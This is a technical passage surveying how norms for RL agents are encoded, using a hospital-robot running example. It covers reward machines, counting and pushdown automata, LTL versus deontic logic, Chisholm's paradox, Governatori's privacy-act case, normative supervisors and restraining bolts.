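Let $x$ be the discounted reward for going from the corridor into ward A and back, and $y$ the discounted reward for going to the station and back. Each trip takes two steps, so the top two runs have returns of $x+\gamma^2y$ and $y+\gamma^2x$, plus the same amount for ward B. The compliant run has the higher return only if $x>y$. The bottom two runs differ only in their one trip, and the compliant one has the higher return only if $y>x$. No Markov reward can meet both conditions, whatever the discount.

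If the robot has one bit of memory that switches on in ward A and off at the station, a penalty of 1 for entering ward B while the bit is on gives compliant runs a return of 0 and violating runs a negative return. This reward depends only on the current transition, provided the bit is part of the state. (The rule for trips from B to A needs a second bit.) So whether a reward is Markov depends on what the state records. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet had it. That reward is non-Markov if the state records only current requests and deliveries, but adding a list of open orders to the state would make it Markov.

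The agent has to see the extra memory too. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) trained agents to visit four letters on a grid in a fixed order, while a separate program, the monitor, tracked their progress and assigned the rewards. Agents that could see the monitor's state learned to succeed every time within 1,000 episodes. An agent that could not see it never learned the task reliably, because stepping onto the letter C sometimes brought it closer to success and sometimes ended in failure, depending on information missing from its own state.

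### From a formula to a reward machine

In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, proposed a way to avoid designing this memory by hand. The designer attaches values to temporal formulas, and an algorithm builds an equivalent MDP whose states include enough history to make the reward Markov. Their formulas look back along the run. For example, $\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi$ ("since") holds if $\psi$ was true at some point up to now and $\varphi$ has been true ever since. With $a$ and $b$ for the two wards and $d$ for disinfecting, as before, the designer would penalise

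$$b \wedge (\neg d\;\mathsf{S}\;a)$$

The bracketed part is true now if $a$ is true now, or if the bracketed part was true one step ago and $d$ is false now. So it is enough to store one truth value, the same bit as before.

Later work varied the logic and the amount of added history. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) covers translations that range from crude to fine. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) presents software for developing and experimenting with such methods. *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards* (2013) argues for formulas that look forward. Giving children dessert because they have been good all day fits a formula about the past, but promising them a film if they tidy their room is more natural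 as a formula about the future.

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. A reward machine has a finite set of machine states, a rule $\delta_u$ that gives the next machine state from the current one and the latest label, and a rule $\delta_r$ that gives the reward. A designer can draw the machine directly or derive it from a formula.

The formula $\mathsf{G}\,(a \rightarrow ((\neg b\,\mathsf{U}\,d) \lor \mathsf{G}\neg b))$ can be turned into an automaton by working out, after each step, what the rest of the run must still satisfy. At the start, this is the formula itself. Once the robot has been in ward A, it must also stay out of ward B until it disinfects. Disinfecting cancels this extra requirement, while entering ward B first makes it impossible to meet. The three possible remainders correspond to the automaton's three states: "clean", "carrying" and "violated".

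**Combine the automaton with the MDP.** Each state of the new model pairs a state $s$ of the building with a state $u$ of the machine. If $L$ is the labelling function, the transition probabilities are

$$P(\langle s',u'\rangle \mid \langle s,u\rangle, a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s'))\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $a$ now stands for the robot's action. Chance affects only the building, and the machine follows automatically. A floor plan with 400 positions gives at most 1,200 pairs.

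**Put rewards on the automaton's transitions.** Here the transition from "carrying" to "violated" gives −1 and every other transition gives 0. On a run that breaks the norm, the machine behaves like this:

| Robot enters | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| ward A | carrying | 0 |
| corridor | carrying | 0 |
| ward B | violated | −1 |
| corridor | violated | 0 |
| station | violated | 0 |

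The machine stays in "violated" because nothing can make the formula true again. The formula doesn't specify whether to penalise later breaches, so if the hospital wants to penalise every breach, the designer can send the machine back to "carrying" after each penalty.

Any standard learning algorithm now works on the pairs. The agent can also use its knowledge of the machine to learn faster. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) describes a method from Toro Icarte and colleagues that reuses each real step by working out what the reward would have been in other machine states. The robot can then learn from one move into ward B what the reward is for arriving with and without having disinfected.

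### Inspecting on every even-numbered shift

LTL can express the disinfection norm, but it fails on some norms that need no more memory. Take "inspect the oxygen store on every even-numbered shift, whatever happens on the others". Let each step of the run be one shift, and let $p$ mean that the robot inspects on it. A tempting formula is

$$\mathsf{X}p \wedge \mathsf{G}\,(p \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\mathsf{X}p)$$

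This requires an inspection on shift 2 and a further inspection two shifts after each one. But it is too strict, because a robot that does an extra inspection on shift 3 would then have to inspect on shifts 5, 7, 9 and so on.

Wolper proved in 1983 that no LTL formula over $p$ expresses this norm. Consider runs in which the robot inspects on every shift but one. The norm allows the gap on an odd-numbered shift and forbids it on an even-numbered one. Wolper showed that a formula with $n$ "next" operators has the same truth value on all such runs with more than $n$ shifts before the gap. Roughly, each "next" moves one step along the run, while "until" and "always" refer to later shifts without specifying how many steps away they are. A formula with three "next" operators therefore has the same truth value whether the gap is at shift 5 or shift 6, although only the gap at shift 6 breaks the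 norm.

To track whether every second shift includes an inspection, a finite automaton needs just two states, "odd" and "even", and switches between them at every shift. To make it a reward machine, the designer subtracts 1 for a missed inspection in the "even" state. Computer scientists call the patterns of finite strings that finite automata recognise regular. LTL over finite runs can express only the star-free ones, which are built from single symbols with "or", "not" and "followed by", without the "star" that repeats a pattern any number of times. The inspection norm needs the star to repeat "any shift, then a shift with an inspection", so LTL over finite runs cannot express it.

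An extra label also solves the problem. If the staff rota already marks each shift as even or odd, the norm is $\mathsf{G}\,(\mathit{even} \rightarrow p)$. So what LTL can express depends on what the labels record, much as what a Markov reward can express depends on what the state records.

### Whether LTL is more expressive than reward machines

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls reward machines "strictly weaker than LTL". It equates them with regular expressions and argues that they cannot express properties of infinite sequences.

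The thesis is partly right that these machines are weaker than LTL. A machine that has to signal success after finitely many steps cannot recognise "disinfect infinitely often", because every finite stretch of a run can continue in a way that satisfies the norm and in a way that breaks it. But the machines are not strictly weaker, because they can express the inspection norm and LTL cannot. On finite runs they are strictly stronger, since finite automata recognise every pattern that LTLf can express and some that it cannot.

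On endless runs, a reward machine can keep giving rewards forever, so it does not need to signal success. Le and colleagues use this to translate LTL into average reward. Their result, which the thesis mentions, covers every LTL formula if the designer may build a new machine for each environment. Reward machines also produce numbers, so they can rank the three waiting places, which a single LTL formula cannot do. The thesis is right that a machine limited to accepting or rejecting finite runs cannot express some properties of infinite sequences. But neither such machines nor reward machines in general are strictly weaker than LTL. For reward machines, this is consistent with Subramani and colleagues' comparison of policy orderings.

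### Taking no more than you have returned

The hospital's linen store requires that the robot never take more sheets than it has returned. No finite automaton can enforce this rule when runs can be arbitrarily long. Suppose an automaton has $n$ states. The $n+1$ histories in which the robot has returned 0, 1, 2, ..., $n$ sheets and taken none can't all lead to different states, so two of them, with $i$ and $j$ returns where $i<j$, must lead to the same state. If the robot then takes $j$ sheets, it complies after $j$ returns but breaks the rule after $i$. The automaton gives the same result for both histories, so it is wrong about one of them.

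*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the machine. A transition can depend on whether each counter is zero, and it can add or subtract a fixed whole number as long as the counter does not go below zero. The linen rule needs one machine state and one counter. Each return adds 1 to the counter. Taking a sheet subtracts 1 if the counter is above zero, and otherwise leaves it at zero and gives a reward of −1.

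In a similar task on a grid, the agent had to visit the letter A some number of times $N$, then B and C, and then D exactly $N$ times. One counting automaton covers every $N$, whereas ordinary reward machines need a separate machine for each. Over 40 trials, the counting method needed far fewer interactions. Much of this reduction comes from training one policy instead of many, so the result does not show that counting makes any single task easier to learn.

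### Leaving by the way you came

A counter records how many times something happened, but not the order of events. Suppose a robot must leave an infectious ward by exactly the route it took in, so that it contaminates no new floor. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to the reward machine, which is a memory where items can be added or removed only at the top. As the robot enters, the machine puts each move on the stack. As the robot leaves, each move must be the opposite of the one on top, which the machine then removes.

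An automaton with one stack can handle more tasks than an automaton with one counter, and two counters are enough to simulate any computer program. But to store a route, a counting automaton has to encode it as a number, for instance in base 4 with one digit per move. Each transition adds only a fixed amount, so recording a late move in a long route can take an enormous number of additions.

Stacks are expensive too if the policy depends on everything in them. With four directions, a stack of at most ten moves can have

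$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^{10} = 1{,}398{,}101$$

different contents. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also let the policy see only the top $k$ items. With $k=1$ there are just five possibilities: one of four moves or an empty stack. For retracing a route this is enough, because the top item determines the next move. For other tasks, they give a condition under which the restricted policy loses nothing. It is enough that states that look alike to the restricted policy have equal value and the same best actions. The full model may be infinite, so in practice a designer would check this with a limit on the size of the stack.

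In their maze experiment, agents had to find a treasure and retrace their steps. The agent that saw only the top of the stack learned the task in 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 mazes. The agent that saw the full stack learned it only in the 5×5 maze, as did a counting agent with ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. A counting agent that also learned from hypothetical machine states never succeeded. The counting agents' results may partly reflect the time limit, because the experimenters ended episodes after a fixed amount of real time and the base-4 arithmetic used much of it. On the letter task, which suits a counter, the counting agent with hypothetical experience did about as well as the agent that saw only the top of the stack, though its results varied more.

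Two further experiments tested longer and continuous tasks. Some agents trained on sequences of four deliveries also completed sequences of eight, provided they used a hierarchical method in which one policy chose subtasks and others carried them out. In a continuous world of moving balls, the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then match their odd or even numbers in reverse order. With the machine, it learned the task on both maps. Without it, an agent with a recurrent neural network, which can form its own memory, improved on the smaller map but learned nothing useful on the larger one. These experiments measured how well the agents completed tasks, not how often a trained agent breaks a norm while pursuing another goal.

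### Storing a value for later

Donnelly and colleagues use the Runtime Monitoring Language, a software-monitoring language whose specifications can store values from events. In one of their examples, an agent that has moved north by some distance $y$ must next move south by the same distance. The specification stores $y$ at the first move and compares it with the second move's distance, so the designer does not have to list the possible distances.

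In the main experiment, the letter A showed a number $N$ from 1 to 10, and the agent then had to visit B, then C, and then visit D $N$ times. The agent with the monitor learned the task for every value tested. Counting automata failed when $N$ was above 3 because the experimenters had defined input events only up to 3. This shows that listing events in advance is inconvenient, but it doesn't show a limit on what counters can express. For values up to 3, the counting agent that used hypothetical experience learned faster than the agent with the monitor.

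Another comparison seems to understate what counting automata can do. In this task, the agent must visit C if it has seen A fewer than $M$ times, and D otherwise. Donnelly and colleagues say that a counting automaton needs a number of branches proportional to $M$, because it can test only whether a counter is zero. But the definition by Bester and colleagues allows a transition to add any fixed number. The machine can set its counter to $M-1$ at the first A and subtract 1 at each later A until the counter reaches zero. From then on, the counter is zero exactly when the agent has seen A at least $M$ times, and the number of machine states is the same for every $M$.

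The Runtime Monitoring Language can express everything that ordinary reward machines can, and more. Nobody has yet worked out its exact expressive power, a question Donnelly and colleagues leave open. Its stored values can make the set of monitor states infinite, and then the standard convergence guarantees for tabular learning no longer apply.

### Returning an item to the person who lent it

Staff lend the robot equipment, and it must return each item to the person who lent it. The natural way to write this norm is with variables for items and people:

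$$\forall x\,\forall p\;\mathsf{G}\,\big(\mathit{lends}(p,x) \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{toOther}(x,p)\;\mathsf{U}\;\mathit{back}(x,p))\big)$$

Whenever person $p$ lends item $x$, the robot gives $x$ to nobody else until $p$ has it back. The quantifiers stand outside the temporal operators because $p$ must refer to the same person at the loan and at the return, which may be hours later.

With a fixed list of 20 items and 50 people, ordinary LTL can express the norm as 1,000 clauses. A single automaton for the norm would need to track who lent each item, if anyone, which gives $51^{20}$ combinations, or about $10^{34}$. Every new employee would also require new clauses, but the quantified formula would stay the same.

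Two recent proposals add first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", to reward machines. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) allows conditions such as "visit all the yellow checkpoints, then any blue one". The machine keeps a list of what the agent has seen since the machine entered its current state, and the "all" condition becomes true once every yellow checkpoint is on the list. An ordinary reward machine would need a state for each subset of yellow checkpoints visited so far, so ten checkpoints would require 1,024 states. The same first-order machine works when there are more checkpoints. But each quantifier applies to a single basic statement within a single condition, so no variable connects a loan to a later return.

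*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) replaces the atomic propositions of LTLf with first-order formulas about numbers, identifiers and other data. One formula can require a warehouse robot to be within a certain distance of a point while carrying object H123 and a weight below 10. A general-purpose solver checks at each step which conditions are true, so the designer no longer has to program a separate test for each one. The paper then follows the standard construction, which replaces each first-order part with a letter, turns the resulting LTLf formula into an automaton and combines the automaton with the MDP.

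The full logic of Olivieri and colleagues has a lookahead operator, which refers to a variable's value at the next step. A formula could use it to carry a lender's name from one step to the next. However, the full logic is undecidable, so no algorithm can always determine whether a formula is satisfiable. They therefore remove lookahead, and they argue that rewards have little use for it anyway. Without it, every first-order part concerns a single moment, so the logic has no more memory than LTLf. They seem too quick to dismiss lookahead, given the lending norm. Their version can still handle that norm if each item carries a tag with the lender's name, because the robot then only has to compare the tag with the recipient when it returns the item.

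Their experiments address a different problem. When an agent is rewarded only for satisfying a whole formula, it has difficulty finding the reward by trial and error. Agents were trained to drive a simulated car around a car park and to move a simulated arm. They could use two remedies: learning from hypothetical machine states, and "hindsight", which treats a place the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal. In the car park, over 20 training runs per method, combining the two was the best method or close to it on every task, and it was the only method that learned a successful policy on the hardest task. The experiments do not test variables that refer to the same person at different times.

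The Runtime Monitoring Language comes closest to expressing the lending norm, since it can bind the item and the lender when the loan is made and require the same pair at the return. It can also interleave sequences of events, so it should be able to handle several open loans at once. In the published experiments, however, it stores only numbers and counts.

### What changes when every run has a last step

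If runs have a maximum length and each step has finitely many possible labels, there are finitely many label sequences. A finite automaton can then recognise any norm about them, if necessary by listing the sequences that comply. Even LTL can express the inspection norm for the next 1,000 shifts, using 500 clauses that each contain a different number of "next" operators. So on a 5,000-step shift, all the norms in this section are finite-state in principle, and the formalisms differ in the size of the encoding.

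Bester and colleagues measured this growth on an office task in which an agent collects an unknown amount of mail, makes one coffee for each recipient and delivers everything. Their counting automaton has three non-terminal states however much mail there is, while the equivalent reward machine grows with the maximum amount. The learning problem can still be large when the machine is small, because the agent faces every combination of position and counter value. If the robot can return at most one sheet per step, the linen counter takes up to 5,001 values over the shift, which with 400 positions gives up to about two million combinations.

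If the policy's input shows only whether the counter is zero, there are 800 combinations to learn. The robot can still keep the linen rule, since it can take a sheet whenever the counter is above zero. But it cannot tell whether it has returned enough sheets to make up five beds, so it may set off for the store too early and come back with only two sheets.

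## Violation, repair and exceptions: deontic logic against temporal logic

The norm "if you block a corridor, clear it and report it" needs little memory, since a machine with a few states can track whether the robot still has a corridor to clear. But it is hard to encode because it is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when the robot has broken another norm.

Governatori (2014) argues in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* that norms differ from other constraints because violating one does not produce an inconsistency. If a model of a robot puts its top speed at two metres per second and a log shows three, either the model or the log is wrong. But if a hospital forbids the robot to block corridors and the log shows it blocking one, the log can be accurate while the prohibition stays in force. A violation can also trigger a further duty, and sometimes fulfilling that duty compensates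 for the violation. The law then treats the whole episode as legal, though obeying the original rule would have been better.

A strong permission suspends a prohibition, and with it any duty to repair. Suppose the hospital allows the robot to hold a corridor shut for an emergency team. The robot then violates nothing by blocking the corridor, and it should not clear it. So the violation, rather than the act alone, has to trigger the repair duty. In Governatori's example, a duty triggered by the act alone would make an organisation destroy data that a court had authorised it to collect.

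### Duties that arise from a violation

Standard deontic logic, the earliest and best-known system, adds an operator $O$ to ordinary logic. Two of its principles matter here. Obligations never conflict, so $O\,p$ rules out $O\,\neg p$. And they carry over to consequences, so $O\,p$ and $O(p \rightarrow q)$ together give $O\,q$. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published four sentences that the system cannot handle. A hospital version is:

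- The robot ought not to block the corridor.
- It ought to be that if the robot does not block the corridor, it sends no alert.
- If the robot blocks the corridor, it ought to send an alert.
- The robot blocks the corridor.

These four sentences are plainly consistent, and none of them follows from the others. Write $k$ for blocking and $r$ for sending the alert. The first two sentences, $O\,\neg k$ and $O(\neg k \rightarrow \neg r)$, give $O\,\neg r$. The last two, $k \rightarrow O\,r$ and $k$, give $O\,r$. So the robot ought to send the alert and ought not to send it, which is inconsistent in the logic.

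Writing the third sentence as $O(k \rightarrow r)$ removes the contradiction but makes the sentence redundant. Not blocking logically implies "if the robot blocks, it sends an alert", so $O(k \rightarrow r)$ already follows from $O\,\neg k$. "If the robot blocks the corridor, it ought to play music" follows in the same way.

Many later systems use a dyadic obligation, $O(p \mid q)$, which means that $p$ is obligatory when $q$ holds. The repair duty becomes $O(r \mid k)$, a separate norm that applies only when there is a violation. A weak permission, the absence of a prohibition, becomes $\neg O(\neg p \mid q)$.

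A repair duty differs from an exception because it leaves the original prohibition in force. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a puzzle that shows the difference. A cottage must have no fence. If it has one, the fence must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence. Inland, a white fence is still a violation, though a milder one than a brown fence. By the sea, a fence of any colour is allowed. Rewriting the second rule as "no fence unless it is white" would drop the prohibition on white fences inland.

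### Rules that other rules can defeat

Defeasible deontic logic handles exceptions by letting some rules block others. A strict rule always gives its conclusion. A defeasible rule, written $\Rightarrow$, gives its conclusion unless there is evidence against it. A defeater, written $\leadsto$, proves nothing itself and only stops another rule from reaching its conclusion. The isolation norm with its fire exception is

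$$\Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{isolation} \qquad\qquad \mathit{fire} \leadsto_O \mathit{isolation}$$

During a fire, the second rule blocks the prohibition. It permits the robot to enter but does not oblige it to. A priority relation settles conflicts between other rules.

The logic also has "counts as" rules, which connect the terms of a norm to plain facts. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives a traffic example. Drivers may not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. To treat the permission as an exception to the prohibition, a self-driving car needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs a rule about safety, perhaps that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

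The theorem prover SPINdle derives conclusions from such rules in time proportional to their size. The normative supervisor (Neufeld and others, 2021) uses it to control a trained agent. At each step, the supervisor turns the labels of the current state into facts, runs the prover and removes the forbidden actions. If every action breaks some norm, it scores the actions by how much they violate and recommends the least bad ones, which lets it handle repair duties. But the agent's policy doesn't take the norms into account, so the agent cannot plan ahead to comply with them. A supervised robot might drive into a part of the building where every way out breaks a rule. Neufeld therefore also uses the prover during training, to decide which actions to punish.

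Many more tools exist for training agents on LTL formulas than on deontic logic, so it would be convenient to use LTL for norms. A few researchers have disagreed sharply about whether LTL can represent norms at all.

### A privacy law that LTL seems to get wrong

Governatori's case against LTL rests on a fictional Privacy Act, which he based on Australian law. It has three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden unless a court order authorises it.
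2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information together, notices its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the collection of personal information. But the organisation never had permission to collect personal information, so it had no permission to collect medical information either, and nothing in the Act excuses the medical collection. Governatori described the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including company lawyers, high court judges and law professors, and all agreed that the medical collection was illegal. He calls this a "pseudo empirical validation" and accepts that only a court could settle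 a real case.

To write the Act in LTL, he translates a prohibition as "always not". Since permission is usually defined as the absence of a prohibition, a permission becomes "not always not", which is the same as "eventually". The duty to make amends causes trouble at once. The natural condition for it is that the prohibition holds and the organisation breaks it:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{personal} \wedge \mathit{personal}$$

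This is a contradiction, so the duty could never arise. Governatori gets round the problem with a new operator, $\varphi \otimes \psi$, which holds if $\varphi$ is always true, or if $\varphi$ fails at some point and $\psi$ is true then or later. The Act becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{N1:}&\quad \neg\mathit{order} \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{personal} \otimes \mathit{destroy})\\
\text{N2:}&\quad \mathit{order} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{personal}\\
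\text{N3:}&\quad \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{personal} \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{medical}\\
\text{N4:}&\quad \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{personal} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{medical}
\end{aligned}$$

The illegal run satisfies all four. N1 holds because the destruction follows the collection, and N2 holds because there is no court order. N3 holds because its "if" part is false, since the organisation did collect personal information. N4 holds because the organisation collected both kinds.

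The formulas also reject conduct that the Act allows:

| Run | Under the Act | Under N1–N4 |
|---|---|---|
| Court order, but the organisation collects nothing | legal | fails N2 |
| No order; collects personal information, then destroys it | legal after amends | fails N4 |
| No order; collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal | illegal | passes |

In the second row, the organisation could satisfy the formulas by collecting some medical records as well.

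### Three formulas that sort the runs

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. "The organisation may collect" and "the organisation will eventually collect" mean completely different things, so N2 and N4 could not have worked. N3 fails too, because once any personal collection has happened, it no longer restricts medical collection. They leave "ought" and "may" out altogether and describe three kinds of run. A run is fully compliant if

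$$\mathsf{G}\,\big(\mathit{order} \vee (\neg\mathit{personal} \wedge \neg\mathit{medical})\big)$$

It is weakly compliant if there is at least one unauthorised collection of personal information, destruction follows each of them, and there is no unauthorised collection of medical information:

$$\mathsf{F}(\neg\mathit{order} \wedge \mathit{personal}) \wedge \mathsf{G}\big((\neg\mathit{order} \wedge \mathit{personal}) \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{destroy}\big) \wedge \mathsf{G}(\neg\mathit{order} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{medical})$$

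And it is violating if

$$\mathsf{F}\,\big(\neg\mathit{order} \wedge (\mathit{medical} \vee (\mathit{personal} \wedge \neg\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{destroy}))\big)$$

Every run satisfies exactly one of the three, and the disputed run comes out as violating.

The formulas are slightly imprecise as statements of law. One act of destruction at the end counts as amends for every earlier collection, even if it destroys only one of several files. Alechina and colleagues note that a real statute would set a time limit, and that "not read until destroyed" would be a better condition than a bare label for destruction. Neither point supports Governatori's argument, since LTL can state a time limit and express "not read until destroyed" directly.

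Governatori had partly anticipated the reply. He concedes that his example defeats only one translation, not LTL itself. He says one could list the runs that break no norm and construct formulas from the list, but he thinks this would be useless because people would first have to work out which norms hold when and which runs violate them. Checking a system against formulas derived from that same system would also always succeed, and so reveal nothing.

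The second complaint does not apply to the three formulas, since anyone can check them against a system that the people who wrote them never saw. The first does apply, because Section 3 of the Act makes one permission depend on another and the formulas do not record that dependence. A person worked out that both permissions depend only on having a court order and wrote "order" in each place. If Parliament later allowed personal collection with the subject's consent, a deontic rule base would need one new rule, and the permission to collect medical information would follow. In LTL, someone would have to work out the consequences again and change all three formulas.

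The example is also weak evidence for deontic logic over temporal logic because, as Governatori points out, the same paradox arises in standard deontic logic. He suspects it affects any logic in which something is permitted if it happens in at least one acceptable state. A state in which somebody commits an offence and makes amends is acceptable in a sense, so the offence counts as permitted.

### No temporal operator for "ought"

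*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of "representing a norm". One is defining an LTL operator that behaves as obligation itself, which the paper proves is impossible. The other is writing a compliance specification, as Alechina and colleagues did.

A run violates $O(p \mid q)$ if at some point $q$ is true and $p$ is false, and otherwise complies with it. Suppose an LTL operator $\mathcal{O}(p,q)$ meant "$p$ is obligatory when $q$" and was true of exactly the compliant runs. The proof then takes four steps.

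1. Take any run that complies with the obligation. It satisfies $\mathcal{O}(p,q)$.
2. Since $\mathcal{O}(p,q)$ means that $p$ is obligatory, its negation means that $p$ is not obligatory, which is a permission.
3. Nobody can violate a permission, so every run complies with it, including this one. The run therefore satisfies $\neg\mathcal{O}(p,q)$.
4. The run satisfies a formula and its negation, which is impossible.

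The only assumption about the environment is that at least one run complies with some obligation.

The proof works for any language in which a run cannot satisfy both a formula and its negation, so moving from LTL to a stronger temporal logic of the same kind would not help. A run can comply with both an obligation and the permission to do otherwise, but only one of the two norms can be in force. The theorem therefore shows that we cannot determine which norms are in force by checking which formulas a run satisfies. It does not affect compliance specifications, because nobody claims that the negation of one expresses a permission.

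For a single obligation $O(p \mid q)$, the compliance specification is $\mathsf{G}(q \rightarrow p)$. An exception goes into the condition, so the isolation norm becomes $\mathsf{G}(\neg\mathit{fire} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{isolation})$. This requires listing the exceptions in advance. Neufeld and colleagues consider this tedious but possible, although some critics deny that anyone can list them all.

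### Generating the specification automatically

Neufeld and colleagues also automate the reasoning that Governatori said people would have to do first. Their algorithm takes as input norms written in defeasible deontic logic and a list of atomic propositions.

1. Choose a set of labels, such as "isolation" and "fire", and treat it as the facts about a state.
2. Run the theorem prover on those facts and the norms to find out what is obligatory.
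3. If something is provably obligatory and the prover cannot show that it is the case, mark the set as bad.
4. Do this for every possible set of labels, then write a formula that says the agent is never in a bad state.

With $n$ propositions there are $2^n$ sets, so the prover must run 1,048,576 times for 20 propositions and about a billion times for 30. The computation happens only once, before training.

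The published formula needs a small correction. For each bad set, it forbids every state that has all the labels in the set, whatever other labels the state has. "Isolation" alone is a bad set, so the formula includes $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{isolation}$, which forbids entering even during a fire. Adding the negation of each absent label, here "and there is no fire", restores the exception.

Actions are harder to handle because state labels describe the situation but not the agent's action. Under a duty to stop at red lights, every state with a red light counts as bad, since no label indicates that the car stops. A second algorithm therefore describes each action by the labels before and after it. This description is approximate because different actions can change the labels in the same way.

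Neufeld and colleagues show the difficulty in a game they designed, in which a merchant crosses a forest to a market and collects wood and ore on the way. One set of norms forbids the merchant from picking up wood unless it has none yet. Under these norms, the best path that satisfied the generated formula matched the path the merchant took under the normative supervisor, and the merchant ended up with one piece of wood. A stricter set also forbids felling a second tree. The formula describes felling as "a tree here now, wood here next", so it would also stop a merchant who already has wood from moving from a cell with a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood is lying.

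The second set of norms, called "pacifist", says that the merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but that if it is in one, it must give up its goods, which is a repair duty. The generated formula was equivalent to $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{danger}$, which forbids ever being in danger. The merchant therefore could not leave its home area, because the way out on this map leads through danger. When the researchers dropped the prohibition and kept only the repair duty, the best path went through both dangerous areas. Under the normative supervisor, the merchant behaved as wanted, obeying the repair duty where danger was unavoidable and keeping out of danger otherwise. These are demonstrations on single paths. The tool for enforcing the formulas was still in development, so the researchers picked out the paths that satisfy them by hand, and there are no success rates to compare.

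### The blocked corridor

The hospital's corridor norm fails in the same two ways. A designer can require that the robot never block a corridor and that it clear any it has blocked, or require only that it clear corridors it has blocked.

| Run | Never block, and clear any blockage | Clear any blockage |
|---|---|---|
| Never blocks the corridor | true | true |
| Blocks it, then clears it | false | true |
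| Blocks it and leaves it | false | false |

Under the first formula, the repair duty has no effect. A run that never blocks a corridor satisfies the clearing part automatically, and a run that blocks one violates the "always" part, so the formula is false whatever the robot does next. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of 0, and a robot trained to maximise that probability has no reason to clear the corridor. Under the second formula, the robot has a reason to clear a corridor it has blocked but no reason to avoid blocking it.

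Neufeld and colleagues prove two general results, under some conditions on how the norms interact. If a specification demands full compliance, removing the repair duty has no effect. The original prohibition can likewise be removed without effect if the specification accepts compliance with the repair duty instead. They think accepting repair is reasonable for a law like the Privacy Act, which offers amends as a defence. It is not reasonable for the philosophers' example "do not kill, but if you kill, kill gently", because killing gently does not make the killing permissible.

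The corridor norm ranks three outcomes, and a single LTL formula cannot express that ranking, just as it cannot rank the three waiting places. Alechina and colleagues' approach separates the outcomes with three formulas, but something outside LTL has to determine which formula the robot should aim for when it cannot satisfy the best one.

### Charging for each violation

Rewards can supply the missing ranking. In 2019, De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the "restraining bolt", which adds a reward whenever an agent's run so far satisfies an LTLf formula. The agent learns on the product of its environment and the formula's automaton. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts the method to norms, because rewarding compliance can backfire.

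Most norms are conditional, and an agent complies with a conditional norm whenever the condition is false. If each compliant step earns a reward, the agent can earn more by taking longer. In experiments with such rewards, agents got stuck in cycles. In one worked example, a merchant gets 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it delivers. A restraining bolt, which adds rewards for compliance, gives it $r$ for each step on which it obeys a norm against felling trees. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, $r$ must be above 103.1 to make obeying better than felling the tree. But it must be below 60.0 to make finishing the journey better than staying among the bandits and failing to escape 15 times, so no value of $r$ meets both conditions.

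The first figure is based on the assumption that the merchant loses $r$ for only a single step after felling the tree. Under the paper's own definition of the bolt, "never fell a tree" stays false after the first breach, so the merchant would lose $r$ at every later step too. The obedient policy is then the best of the three once $r$ exceeds about 22, and it remains the best until $r$ passes 60, when dawdling becomes better. But the bolt that works in this example has the corridor problem, because a merchant that has felled one tree loses nothing further by felling another.

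Normative restraining bolts punish violations instead of rewarding compliance. The designer negates the compliance specification to get a formula for violation, such as $\mathsf{F}(q \wedge \neg p)$, and attaches a penalty to it. An agent that triggers no norm now gets neither reward nor penalty, so it gains nothing by waiting. After each penalty the automaton resets, as the disinfection machine could, so the next violation brings the same penalty. For duties to maintain a condition over a period, the automaton instead returns to its previous state, and the agent keeps receiving penalties while the violation continues. Exceptions use a second formula whose reward cancels the penalty. Entering the isolation room might bring a penalty of 10, for example, and a formula for entering during a fire would add a reward of 10. The formulas can also mention actions directly, so the designer need not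 describe an action by its effects.

For the corridor, the designer would use two penalties, say 5 for blocking and 20 for failing to clear up by a deadline:

$$\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{block} \;\; (-5) \qquad\qquad \mathsf{F}\,\big(\mathit{block} \wedge (\neg\mathit{clear}\;\mathsf{U}\;\mathit{deadline})\big) \;\; (-20)$$

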